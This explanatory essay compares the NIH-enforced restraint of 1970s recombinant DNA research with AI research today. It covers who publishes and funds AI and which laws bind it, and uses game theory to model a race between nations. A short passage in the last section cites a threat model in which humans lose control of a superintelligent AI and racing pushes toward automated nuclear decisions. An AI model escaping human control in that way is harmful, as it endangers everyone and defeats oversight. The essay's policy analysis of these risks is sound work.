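# AI research without a common funder: international spread, national rivalry and responsibility for restraint

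## How did one American funder restrain a whole field of biology in the 1970s?

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists in the United States first made it in the early 1970s, and some of them soon worried that they might create a new disease. In 1974 a group of researchers asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments. In 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, in California, drew up terms for resuming them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued rules stricter than the Asilomar terms, and its grantees had to follow them to keep their funding.

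Artificial intelligence (AI) research has no such funder. Laboratories in the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere do the work, private firms pay for most of it, and no single government's law covers them all. People who work on AI safety look to the biologists as a model, but how useful that model is depends on what restrained the biologists. AI researchers could copy the scientists' own caution if that was enough, but they may not be able to achieve the same restraint if it took one body with most of the money.

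Collective restraint means many researchers or laboratories avoiding, slowing or limiting a line of work by common decision. A lever is something one body can use to change what most of a research field does, such as a condition attached to grants.

### The pause of 1974 and the meeting at Asilomar

To combine DNA from two organisms, a biologist cuts it with enzymes that leave matching ends, mixes the pieces so that they join, and uses a carrier, such as a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA, to get the joined molecule into a host cell. When the host divides, every new cell carries the foreign DNA. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, and much of the worry arose because this bacterium lives in the human gut.

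In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli* to DNA from a virus that causes cancer in laboratory animals. The next step was to put the combined DNA into the bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg put the experiment on hold after talking with colleagues. The following summer, at a conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer described a method that made joining DNA far easier, and attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards. The Academy formed a committee chaired by Berg.

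In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. It also asked them to weigh carefully any plan to link animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

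Nobody knew how large the danger was. In NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a federal notice that combined the agency's decision on the rules with a draft assessment of their environmental effects, officials acknowledged that they knew of no hazardous organism produced by the technique. They estimated the risk of a hypothetical low-risk experiment by assuming that an organism had a 1 in 100 chance of escaping, then a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving outside, then a 1 in a million chance of settling somewhere it could multiply. The product is one in a trillion. They had no numbers for the remaining steps (reaching a victim and making enough of a harmful protein), so they assumed the worst and set each probability to 1. The result applies to a single organism, and biologists grow a great many at a time, so the risk from a whole experiment would be higher.

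The meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in February 1975. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers. They concluded that most experiments should go ahead behind barriers matched to the supposed hazard, and that a few should wait. The process was rougher than its reputation suggests. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a history written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to look for lessons for AI safety, reports that the organisers had expected no consensus and planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. Participants insisted on voting and backed the document overwhelmingly, though James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against it. The evening before, a law professor had explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if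 somebody fell ill, and the talk seems to have frightened the audience into agreement.

Up to this point the restraint was voluntary. Grace reports that all scientists observed the pause, including those who thought it misguided, although nobody could have punished them for ignoring it. This counts against the view that restraint requires a funder.

But the pause required rather little of researchers. It covered a short list of experiments and lasted about seven months, and everyone knew that a meeting would reconsider it. The field was small, and its most eminent members had signed the letter. The rules that came afterwards were more demanding, since they had no end date and cost money to follow. NIH officials considered relying on the Asilomar recommendations alone but decided against it. They wrote that compliance was high but that disregard carried no sanction, and they expected compliance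 to erode with time. Because NIH stepped in, no one found out whether they were right.

### How the grant condition worked

In October 1974 the government set up the advisory committee that Berg's group had asked for. The committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, first met in San Francisco immediately after Asilomar. Through 1975 its members argued over three successive drafts of the guidelines, then compared them side by side and voted item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, took the result to a public meeting attended by lawyers, ethicists and environmentalists, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) made them binding immediately on its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, who numbered about 25,000 across all fields.

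NIH's rules were stricter than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar. The Asilomar document's wording required only minimal containment for one experiment with DNA from the monkey virus SV40, but NIH put the experiment in one of the two highest containment levels.

A university biologist who wanted a grant in late 1976 to put animal genes into *E. coli* would have gone through roughly the following steps, which NIH staff had laid out that June.

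1. The biologist works out whether the guidelines allow the experiment at all. NIH prohibited some kinds outright, among them work with DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, the transfer of genes for potent toxins and venoms, and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.
2. If the experiment is permissible, the biologist places it in one of four classes of increasing possible danger. The class depends on such things as how dangerous the source organism is, how well the carrier and host survive outside a laboratory, and how closely the source is related to humans. Monkey DNA ranked as riskier than DNA from simpler animals.
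3. The class fixes the physical containment, on a scale from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. P2 added equipment for sterilising waste and limits on who could come in. P3 required controlled access, an inward flow of air and ventilated cabinets for all open work. P4 meant a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and gas-tight cabinets that workers reached into through attached gloves.
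4. Riskier work also needs a weakened host. For one grade of this "biological containment", the chance of the cloned DNA surviving in a natural environment had to be no more than one in a hundred million, and the advisory committee had to certify the strain before anyone used it.
5. A biohazards committee at the biologist's own university reviews the plan and certifies it. The certificate goes in with the application.
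6. The scientists who review the application for NIH make their own assessment of the containment. They can recommend refusal if the applicant's proposal is irresponsible.
7. Before any money moves, a new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities at NIH checks the papers and clears the award. Disputes go up to a committee of senior officials, then if necessary to the advisory committee.

The checks continued after the award. Grantees who wanted to change an experiment significantly had to ask first. Each yearly renewal needed a new certificate from the university's committee, and grantees had to report accidents and serious illnesses. NIH kept a central register of projects so that it could reach everyone quickly if a real hazard turned up. It also wrote to biologists who already held grants to ask whether their work complied, and they had to stop the parts that did not.

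Following the NIH guidelines was expensive. A safety cabinet cost about $5,000, and NIH estimated that labs would need one for every three people doing P3 work. Refitting an older building's ventilation to P3 standard cost about $200 per square foot, and a small P4 facility cost about $750,000. Fewer than 30 facilities in the country could potentially qualify as P4. Ignoring the requirements would have saved a biologist money and perhaps a year or more, so it mattered that NIH's stated penalty for breaking the guidelines was the loss of the grant or contract.

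Fredrickson used the penalty against Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline had tried without authorisation to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with the blood disorder thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. Fredrickson appointed a committee of NIH employees, which found that Cline had broken both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. The sanctions affected his existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. Because Cline broke two sets of rules, the case is not a clean test of the guidelines alone. NIH had no authority in Israel or Italy, but because the rules were a condition of American funding, it could still penalise Cline for what he did there.

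### Why the condition had so much force

A threat to withdraw funding works only on people who need it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, with the "lion's share" coming from NIH and the National Science Foundation. Grace says that NIH alone provided a majority of the funding, and concludes that this forced almost all biological researchers to follow the rules.

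Other federal agencies soon extended the guidelines to most of the research that NIH did not fund. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first version bound only research that NIH supported, but a committee of all the interested federal agencies then agreed to adopt the guidelines and require the researchers they funded to follow them. Congress had passed no law on the subject, but agencies could enforce the rules by withholding funding.

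Five features seem to explain why this arrangement worked, and they can be used to judge any substitute for it elsewhere.

- Reach, or how much of the work the rules cover. Here it was most American academic research, and after the other agencies joined, nearly all of the federally funded part.
- A penalty that people fear. Losing a grant could end a laboratory, and NIH needed no court to impose it.
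- Monitoring. The university committees, the check before each award, the register and the accident reports gave NIH a fair idea of who was doing what. It relied heavily on what scientists reported about themselves, however, and nobody from NIH watched experiments.
- Power to revise the rules. Fredrickson resisted turning the guidelines into formal regulations partly because he wanted to be able to change them quickly as evidence came in.
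- Assurance, meaning that each laboratory knows that the others are bound too.

The fourth of these worked badly at first. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was their lack of a clear revision procedure, more than their strictness, and that a proposal to relax a rule could therefore look like an attempt to break it. NIH did not complete a major revision until December 1978, but then revised the guidelines about every three months.

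Assurance, meaning the knowledge that other laboratories are following the same rules, is the feature that people most easily overlook. Fredrickson wrote in his decision of June 1976 that cautious rules for one group of scientists would not be enough, and that everyone had to observe the precautions. He was thinking of safety, since one careless laboratory could release the organism that all the others had kept in. Assurance also matters for competition, because a laboratory that waits a year for a P3 room wants to know that its rivals are waiting too. Scientists' own judgement was a poor substitute for this knowledge. Grace found Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organisers, all remarking that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Under the NIH system a biologist did not have to trust anybody's judgement, because a rival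 with an NIH grant had signed the same papers and could lose the same money.

### Where the lever stopped

The guidelines did not bind companies or anyone else working on private money. NIH knew this from the start. Three weeks before issuing them, Fredrickson met industry representatives to explain the guidelines, and could only say he hoped they would comply. In the following years, members of Congress proposed bills to extend the rules to private industry, but none became federal law. Some states and towns acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

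As far as anyone can tell, the companies complied anyway. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their plans to the advisory committee, whose members then had to decide whether to close their meetings to protect trade secrets. Grace says the commercial sector followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic institutions did. She points to social pressure and companies' strong incentives, and companies also had more money to spend on safety than universities. The threat of legislation presumably helped too. The guidelines therefore governed more of the field than the grants did, which is good evidence that a funder can influence work it doesn't fund. But this influence was weaker, because a company could have stopped volunteering, and NIH had no grant to cancel.

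NIH had even less control over foreign laboratories. Its officials considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA work as an alternative to the guidelines. They rejected the idea partly because the work could continue with other funds, both in the United States and abroad, and because the country would then lose its influence over safety standards elsewhere. Fredrickson said that there was no way to ban the research worldwide and that he saw no need to try. But NIH could set an example. It sent the guidelines to the science attachés of foreign embassies in Washington, and on the day it released them, the head of its new office left for Geneva to brief the World Health Organization.

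Other governments mostly wrote their own rules. Britain began before the Americans had finished. In January 1975 a working party reported to Parliament that the research should continue with caution, and the government then created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. The group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who had no counterpart on the American committee, and their presence led British policy to differ noticeably from American policy from 1976 to 1978. The European Molecular Biology Organization followed what NIH was doing and planned a voluntary register of European research. NIH therefore restrained only the largest single part of the field, while the governments of other industrialised countries, whose scientists had been at Asilomar and shared the same worries, chose to do something similar.

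The Soviet Union was a troubling exception. The organisers of Asilomar had deliberately left military uses off the agenda. In July 1975 the general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency assured one of them, David Baltimore, that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons. The Soviet Union had signed that convention in 1972, but in the following years it built a large secret biological weapons programme, part of it concealed within a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. One of the programme's aims was to use genetic engineering to make disease organisms more dangerous, for example by making them resistant to antibiotics.

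None of the five features applied there. The grants were not American, outsiders could not see the work, and the treaty had no inspectors. The biologists' openness did not protect them from a state with the opposite aim. Western laboratories did not abandon their own precautions in response, and it is hard to see how that would have helped them. The guidelines dealt with laboratory accidents, and a P3 room in California prevented the same accidents whatever anyone was doing in Russia.

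### Why the controls came off

By the early 1980s the United States and Britain had dismantled nearly all of their controls. The two explanations for this suggest different conclusions about how long collective restraint can last.

The first is that the feared danger did not appear. Walters argues that recombinant DNA research, in hindsight, posed no unique hazards, but that the caution of the 1970s was reasonable given what people knew then. He estimates that this caution delayed research by two or three years at most. By the beginning of 1979 Singer, one of the earliest to urge care, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported making the remaining guidelines voluntary, or even abolishing the committee they had asked for. Fredrickson kept the committee and relaxed the rules further. On this view the system worked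 as its designers intended, because they set strict rules when they knew little about the risks and relaxed them as they learned more.

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, disputes this. Drawing on the records of policymaking in both countries, she argues that the issue was settled by pressure from social interests, including national governments, transnational corporations and the new genetic engineering firms, and that the technical problems were never resolved. Scientific uncertainty lasted throughout the period, so nobody could have derived the right policy from the science. The technique, however, had begun to promise profits. After 1978 a general push for deregulation combined with fear of falling behind foreign competitors. In Britain these pressures overcame the reservations of the trade union members, and British policy came back into line with American policy.

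These accounts are hard to tell apart on the available evidence. Walters notes that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, which one would expect whether they were all reading the same reassuring results or all watching each other's industries. The scientists' change of mind could also support either account, since they had careers at stake and Wright counts them among the interests. Berg, who was no critic of the process, told Grace that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban.

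The first explanation is incomplete. NIH's own officials had pointed out in 1976 that some hazards, such as a bacterium that made a poison, would become apparent quickly, while others, such as a stray piece of cancer-causing DNA, might go unnoticed for many years. Five or six years without accidents were therefore good evidence against the fast hazards but much weaker evidence against the slow ones, yet NIH relaxed the controls for both. Most likely, the lack of accidents made this defensible, and competition had considerable influence on how quickly it happened. Because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe, nobody learned whether the controls would have held if the danger had been real but slow to appear.

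Federal funding was also becoming a weaker means of restraint because industry's spending was growing faster. According to NIH figures that Walters cites, the federal government spent $6.8 billion on medical and health-related research and development in 1986, and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 federal spending had roughly doubled to $13.4 billion, while industry's had tripled to $18.6 billion. If officials had tried that year to repeat what they did in 1976, all the federal agencies together could have attached conditions to only about two-fifths of the combined money.

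## Who does AI research, who pays for it and whose laws apply?

NIH could restrain American biologists because it paid for most of their work and they all lived under one government. Whether anyone could restrain AI researchers in the same way depends on where they work, who funds them and which governments can bind them. The answers depend on what one counts. Papers come from many countries and mostly from universities, but the most prominent models come from a few firms in the United States and China, and most of the money is private and American.

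### Papers

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. China accounted for 17.8% of the 2024 papers, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6%, the United States for 7.3% and the rest of the world for 17.1%. The other 39% have no known origin because OpenAlex, the bibliographic database used for the count, lacks usable information on where their authors work. That unknown share jumped in 2024, probably because the database changed, so the three-percentage-point fall in the American share that year may mean very little.

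Other counts put China's share about twice as high. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, uses the same database and reports 33.1% for 2024 and 35.9% for 2025. Most of the gap arises because Hung counts only papers with a known institution, about 51% of the AI papers in OpenAlex. Excluding papers of unknown origin from Stanford HAI's figures as well raises China's share from 17.8% to 29.2% and the American share from 7.3% to 12.0%.

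The two estimates for 2024 still differ by about four points, for at least two reasons. Stanford HAI gives one full credit to every country with an author on a paper. Hung divides a single credit among the authors, so a paper by four Americans, one Chinese and one French researcher counts as four-sixths American. The two also define AI differently. Stanford HAI runs a classifier over computer science papers and includes fields such as computer vision, while Hung takes only papers tagged as AI or machine learning. The last step, from 33% to 36%, is another year of growth, and Hung treats the 2025 figure as provisional because databases take time to index new papers.

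China probably produces around three in ten of the world's AI papers, and the United States about one in eight, if the papers of unknown origin are divided among countries in the same way as the rest. Neither country has a majority, but output is more concentrated than it was a few years ago. Hung calculated a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, for nine leading producers, counting the European Union as one. In 2020 their output was about as concentrated as if five equal producers had shared it, and in 2025 as if fewer than four had. China's growth explains most of the change.

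The most-cited work comes from fewer places. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China, according to Stanford HAI. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each, so the figures overlap. For 2024, the ten leading places have 155 credits between them for 100 papers, so many of the papers must be international.

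Universities wrote about 68% of the 2024 papers whose authors' employers are known, government institutions 12% and companies 11%. Companies wrote six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. This drop may reflect less publishing rather than less research. Hung suggests that some American work has moved into company laboratories whose results are less likely to appear in OpenAlex. Counts of papers therefore leave out part of the research that people worried about advanced AI would most like to restrain.

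### Models

The usual source for data on the models themselves is a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Stanford HAI's February 2026 snapshot of the list contains 95 notable models for 2025. Of these, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

Companies alone made 87 of the 95 models, or 91.6%. Companies and universities together made five, universities alone made one, and other kinds of organisation made the remaining two. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11.

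How Epoch AI chooses the models affects these proportions. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of documentation for the list, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
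- equivalent historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

An older description, in Epoch AI's *AI Models*, sets the citation threshold at only 1,000 and notes that the list is not exhaustive. Raising that threshold made it harder for academic work to qualify by citations alone. The tests for cost and users favour companies, because few universities can spend heavily on one model or serve a million people. Industry's 91.6% therefore partly reflects the definition, and a broader list would include more university models.

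The bias matters less for the question of restraint, since most proposals for restraint are aimed at the expensive and widely used models. Still, a notable model need not be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. Epoch AI's *Overview* uses a narrower definition of "frontier" that is easier to measure, counting a model if it was among the ten with the most training computation when it came out. A university would find it even harder to get a model onto that list.

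Outsiders can see much less of this work than NIH could see of its grantees' experiments. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing parameter counts, training data sizes or training times for several of their largest models. For the largest models, researchers often have to estimate even the amount of computation from the hardware a company is thought to have used.

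### Money

Stanford HAI estimates that the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investment over the same twelve years came to roughly $471 billion, 23 times as much. In 2025 alone, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies.

The two sums are not strictly comparable. The private figure covers venture capital and similar deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It overstates what investors spend on research, because much of the money pays for sales staff and data centres. But it also leaves out the large amounts that established companies such as Google spend on AI from their own revenue. Even with generous allowances for both, the federal government is a minor funder.

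A condition like NIH's would attach to grants, which made up $15.9 billion of the $20.4 billion. No single agency dominates these grants. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, gave 41.6% of federal AI grant money, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave 37.6%. The Departments of Energy, Commerce, Agriculture and Defense gave smaller amounts. American AI research would therefore lack a single public funder even without the companies.

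Private investors put $20.9 billion into European AI companies in 2025. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts in Europe over 2013–2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. This total is not comparable with the American $20.4 billion, because the European data exclude grants and often record the maximum value of a contract instead of what a government paid. The nearest American equivalent is about $4.6 billion, for contracts and similar agreements. European governments may well spend more on grants than on contracts, as the American government does, but these figures don't show whether they do.

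China's total is the hardest to establish. Private investment there was $12.4 billion in 2025, about a twenty-third of the American figure, but the Chinese state also invests through guidance funds. These are venture capital funds that national and local governments set up to earn a return and support favoured industries. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's summary of the report, mentions $912 billion deployed "across industries, including AI". The full report from Stanford HAI gives the same total and estimates that $184 billion of it went to AI companies.

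The $912 billion figure comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which matched records of 1,863 government funds with China's company register. Because the funds often invest in other funds, the researchers traced the money through up to four layers and linked more than 90% of it to particular firms. They found that 23% by value went to AI firms, which is about $210 billion, not $184 billion. Part of the difference could be money that couldn't be traced to a firm, since 23% of nine-tenths of the total is about $189 billion, but this is a guess.

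*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, wrongly says the AI money went to 1.4 million firms. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million AI firms in the register, but the funds invested in only 45,419 firms in total, including those outside AI.

On the two estimates, state money averaged between $18 billion and $21 billion a year over the decade to mid-2023, more than private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025. These figures probably overstate spending on research, because the researchers identified AI firms from keywords in their business registrations, and some of those firms may do little that a scientist would recognise as AI.

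These funds give Chinese officials a kind of influence over companies that American officials don't have. A government agency usually manages the fund and can veto its investments, and among AI firms with both kinds of backing, 71% received government money first. An official could in principle make safety a condition of investment. However, many of the 1,863 funds belong to cities and provinces whose officials want to build up local industry, which gives them a reason to fund companies that a neighbouring government turned away. The central government would have to bind local governments to the same conditions before it could use the funds as NIH used grants.

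### How much a grant condition would reach

Suppose NSF copied NIH and required every researcher with one of its AI grants to follow safety rules. Nobody publishes the share of AI papers each agency supports, but we can estimate it roughly from the figures above and a few assumptions.

1. Papers of unknown origin come from the same countries as the others. The United States then has 12.0% of the world's AI papers.
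2. Only university researchers depend on grants. They write about 51% of American AI papers, which is 6.1% of the world's.
3. NSF supports those papers in proportion to its share of federal AI grant money, 37.6%. That brings the figure down to 2.3%.
4. Among notable models, the condition covers only those that a university made or helped to make. There were six in 2025. If the United States had the same share of these as of all notable models, and NSF funded 37.6% of the American ones, the condition would cover about one model out of 95.

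The third assumption is the weakest, because a paper often draws on several grants and a condition attached to any one of them would apply. The table's second and third cases are therefore more generous. In the second, every American university paper has some NSF funding. In the third, every Chinese university paper has some funding from a single Chinese agency, and Chinese universities write about 55% of that country's papers. Both cases also treat all six university-linked models as coming from the agency's own country.

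| Case | Share of world AI papers | Notable models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, in proportion to its grants | about 2% | about 1 of 95 |
| NSF, funding every American university paper | about 6% | at most 6 of 95 |
| A Chinese agency, funding every Chinese university paper | about 16% | at most 6 of 95 |

Even in the most favourable case, the condition would leave out five-sixths of the papers and almost all the models. This estimate includes only people whom the condition would formally bind. AI companies might adopt a science agency's rules voluntarily, as biotechnology firms did with the NIH guidelines, but they have less reason to. The biotechnology firms were new to a field that NIH had built, while the AI companies already lead theirs and do not need NSF's money or approval.

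A condition that applied only to grantees would also give university researchers who disliked it one more reason to leave for companies. Hung cites work by Jurowetzki and colleagues that measured a growing flow of American AI researchers in that direction. Highly cited researchers and specialists in deep learning, the method behind current models, were the most likely to go.

### Co-authors and migrants

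Many AI researchers work with colleagues abroad and some move there, so national figures make AI research look more divided by country than it is. If one country restrains its research, these connections could spread the restraint to other countries or help the work move abroad.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) is the most detailed study of cross-border work. It covers nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and links countries whose researchers wrote papers together. Raw counts would be misleading, because countries that publish a lot co-author with almost everybody. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. So for each year the study estimated how many joint papers there would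 be if countries chose their partners at random, given how much each collaborated overall. It counted a tie as significant if the actual number averaged more than two standard deviations above the expected one over 2017–2021.

By this test the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had no significant tie with each other. American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint papers over time, but fewer than the growth of their international work would predict, and the shortfall widened from 2000 to 2021. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

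Gallo and colleagues describe this as polarisation into two spheres of influence, which may be too strong. They also found that most of the largest producers were drifting apart from one another, including the largest in Europe, and great-power rivalry is unlikely to explain the distance between France and Germany. Part of the reason may be that countries with large research communities have less need of foreign partners. Two countries can also publish fewer joint papers than expected and still publish a great many. The study does suggest that rules agreed among American and British researchers would spread more easily to Germany than to China, and that a handful of countries have close working links with both sides.

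The pattern probably also varies by subject. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. It found that international collaboration in machine learning became more concentrated while collaboration with industry shrank, and that companies increasingly led large collaborations in language processing.

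Data on migration are poorer. Stanford HAI relies on Zeki, a data company that identifies AI authors and inventors from papers, datasets and models but does not cover China. Zeki counted 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, compared with 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. More still move to the United States than leave, but the net gain, measured as a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number moving to the country has dropped by 89% since 2017.

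These declines are steep, but even at the peak the net gain was tiny compared with the number of researchers already there. The small flow is little evidence that researchers would stay if their own government restricted their work, because they had no such restrictions to escape in these years. The figures also do not show how many people moved between the two countries where it would matter most, because Zeki leaves China out.

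### Laws

The governments whose laws matter most to AI research have been moving in different directions. Stanford HAI records that in early 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of advanced models to report to the government. Later that year California passed SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The European Union began to apply its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. China finished rules on labelling AI-generated content. These measures deal with disclosure, labelling and risk management, but unlike the NIH guidelines, none of them rules out whole classes of experiment.

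In December 2025 another American order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. It also told federal agencies to consider withholding money from states that keep such laws. So the American government does see funding as a way to change what others do about AI, and it has used the threat of withholding money to discourage rules.

European law is the most ambitious of these, but Europe produced only two of the 95 notable models of 2025. The AI Act can still bind an American or Chinese company that offers its model in the European market. But a company that finds the terms too burdensome can stay out of that market and continue its research at home.

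The American and Chinese governments matter most for frontier models. Their countries together produced up to 80 of the 95 notable models. Nearly all the developers are companies, so the two governments would have to act through law or some other leverage over them, since grants would have little effect. There are few enough parties for an agreement to be practical, but if either government refused, a large part of the work would be unrestrained.

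Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed on rules for every AI paper written in their countries, nearly three-fifths of the papers with a known origin would still come from elsewhere. Restraining published research would therefore require many governments, or some body that researchers everywhere already answer to. Fewer governments could be enough to restrain the models themselves, because a published method is of limited use at the frontier without a great deal of money, and American companies received 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025.

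## Why can't AI researchers in different countries simply agree to hold back?

AI researchers in the United States, China and elsewhere could in principle agree to hold back without waiting for their governments, as biologists did in 1974 when they paused certain experiments at the request of Berg's committee. But nobody could enforce such an agreement, so it would last only while each side preferred keeping it to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when both sides would prefer to keep it.

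### Two games

Suppose there are only two research communities, A and B. Each has to decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hold back from a dangerous line of AI research or carry on. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both carry on, each scores 1. If only one carries on, it scores 4 because it gets the technology and the lead, and the other scores 0.

If B holds back, A gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by holding back. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by carrying on, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both carry on and score 1 when they could have scored 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking it and knows that the other would too.

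Now suppose racing is itself dangerous, perhaps because a community that rushes may lose control of what it builds. A community that carries on alone then gets only 2, and the other scores stay the same.

| What happens | A's score in the prisoner's dilemma | A's score if racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A carries on alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both carry on | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

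The second game is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. A's average score is then 3*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it carries on. Holding back is better for A when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one half.

The change from one game to the other is gradual. If carrying on alone were worth 2.5, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back. At 2.9 it would need to be about 91% sure, and at 3 or above no amount of confidence would be enough.

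Restraint also becomes harder as the number of participants grows. Suppose A faces ten other communities that decide independently, and restraint fails if even one of them carries on. For A to be more than half sure that all ten will hold back, each must be more than 93% likely to do so. The biologists of 1974 were a small group who mostly knew one another, whereas AI researchers are much more numerous and know less about what the others are doing.

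### What a penalty changes

A funder like NIH that took 2 from the payoff of anyone who carried on would secure restraint in either game, provided it covered both communities. Neither side would have to trust the other, because holding back would be the better choice whatever the other did. In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying on alone would yield 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from holding back together. Carrying on together would yield −1 instead of 1, less than the 0 from holding back alone. In the assurance game, carrying on alone would yield 0, so the case for holding back would be stronger still.

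But suppose the funder covers only A. A holds back in both games, for the same reasons as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, B then gets 3 if it holds back and 4 if it carries on, so it carries on. A ends up with 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no funder. In the assurance game, B gets 3 if it holds back and only 2 if it carries on, so it holds back. A funder with power over only one side is therefore enough to make both sides hold back in the assurance game, as long as B knows about the penalty and believes it will keep A from carrying on.

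Any penalty above 1 would give the same results. A smaller one still helps in the assurance game, because A doesn't need to be as confident that B will hold back. With a penalty of 0.5, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do so.

All these numbers are illustrative. The dispute about AI is over which game applies, and that depends mostly on what a country or laboratory would get by carrying on alone. The history of recombinant DNA fits the assurance game fairly well. NIH's restrictions covered only American research, and other industrialised countries then restrained their own biologists. But their governments had heard the same warnings and might have acted without the American example.

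### Which game are AI researchers in?

Many people in the industry think AI researchers face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons to think that racing is less beneficial than this suggests. First, at most one country can win, and it may not be the one most eager to race. Second, a race could lead to war. It would encourage governments to automate military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so rivals could disagree about who was stronger, and a government that feared losing its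 nuclear deterrent might be quick to strike in a crisis. Third, people could lose control of an AI far more intelligent than they are, which would hurt the winner as much as the loser.

Some of the counterarguments to the second reason also weaken the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. Others they cite think spies would soon erase any lead. If these sceptics are right, a race is less likely to start a war, and winning it is also worth less.

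Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. An official who accepts it will think carrying on alone is worth 4 and treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, even if it isn't one.

### A model in which self-interest favours a moratorium

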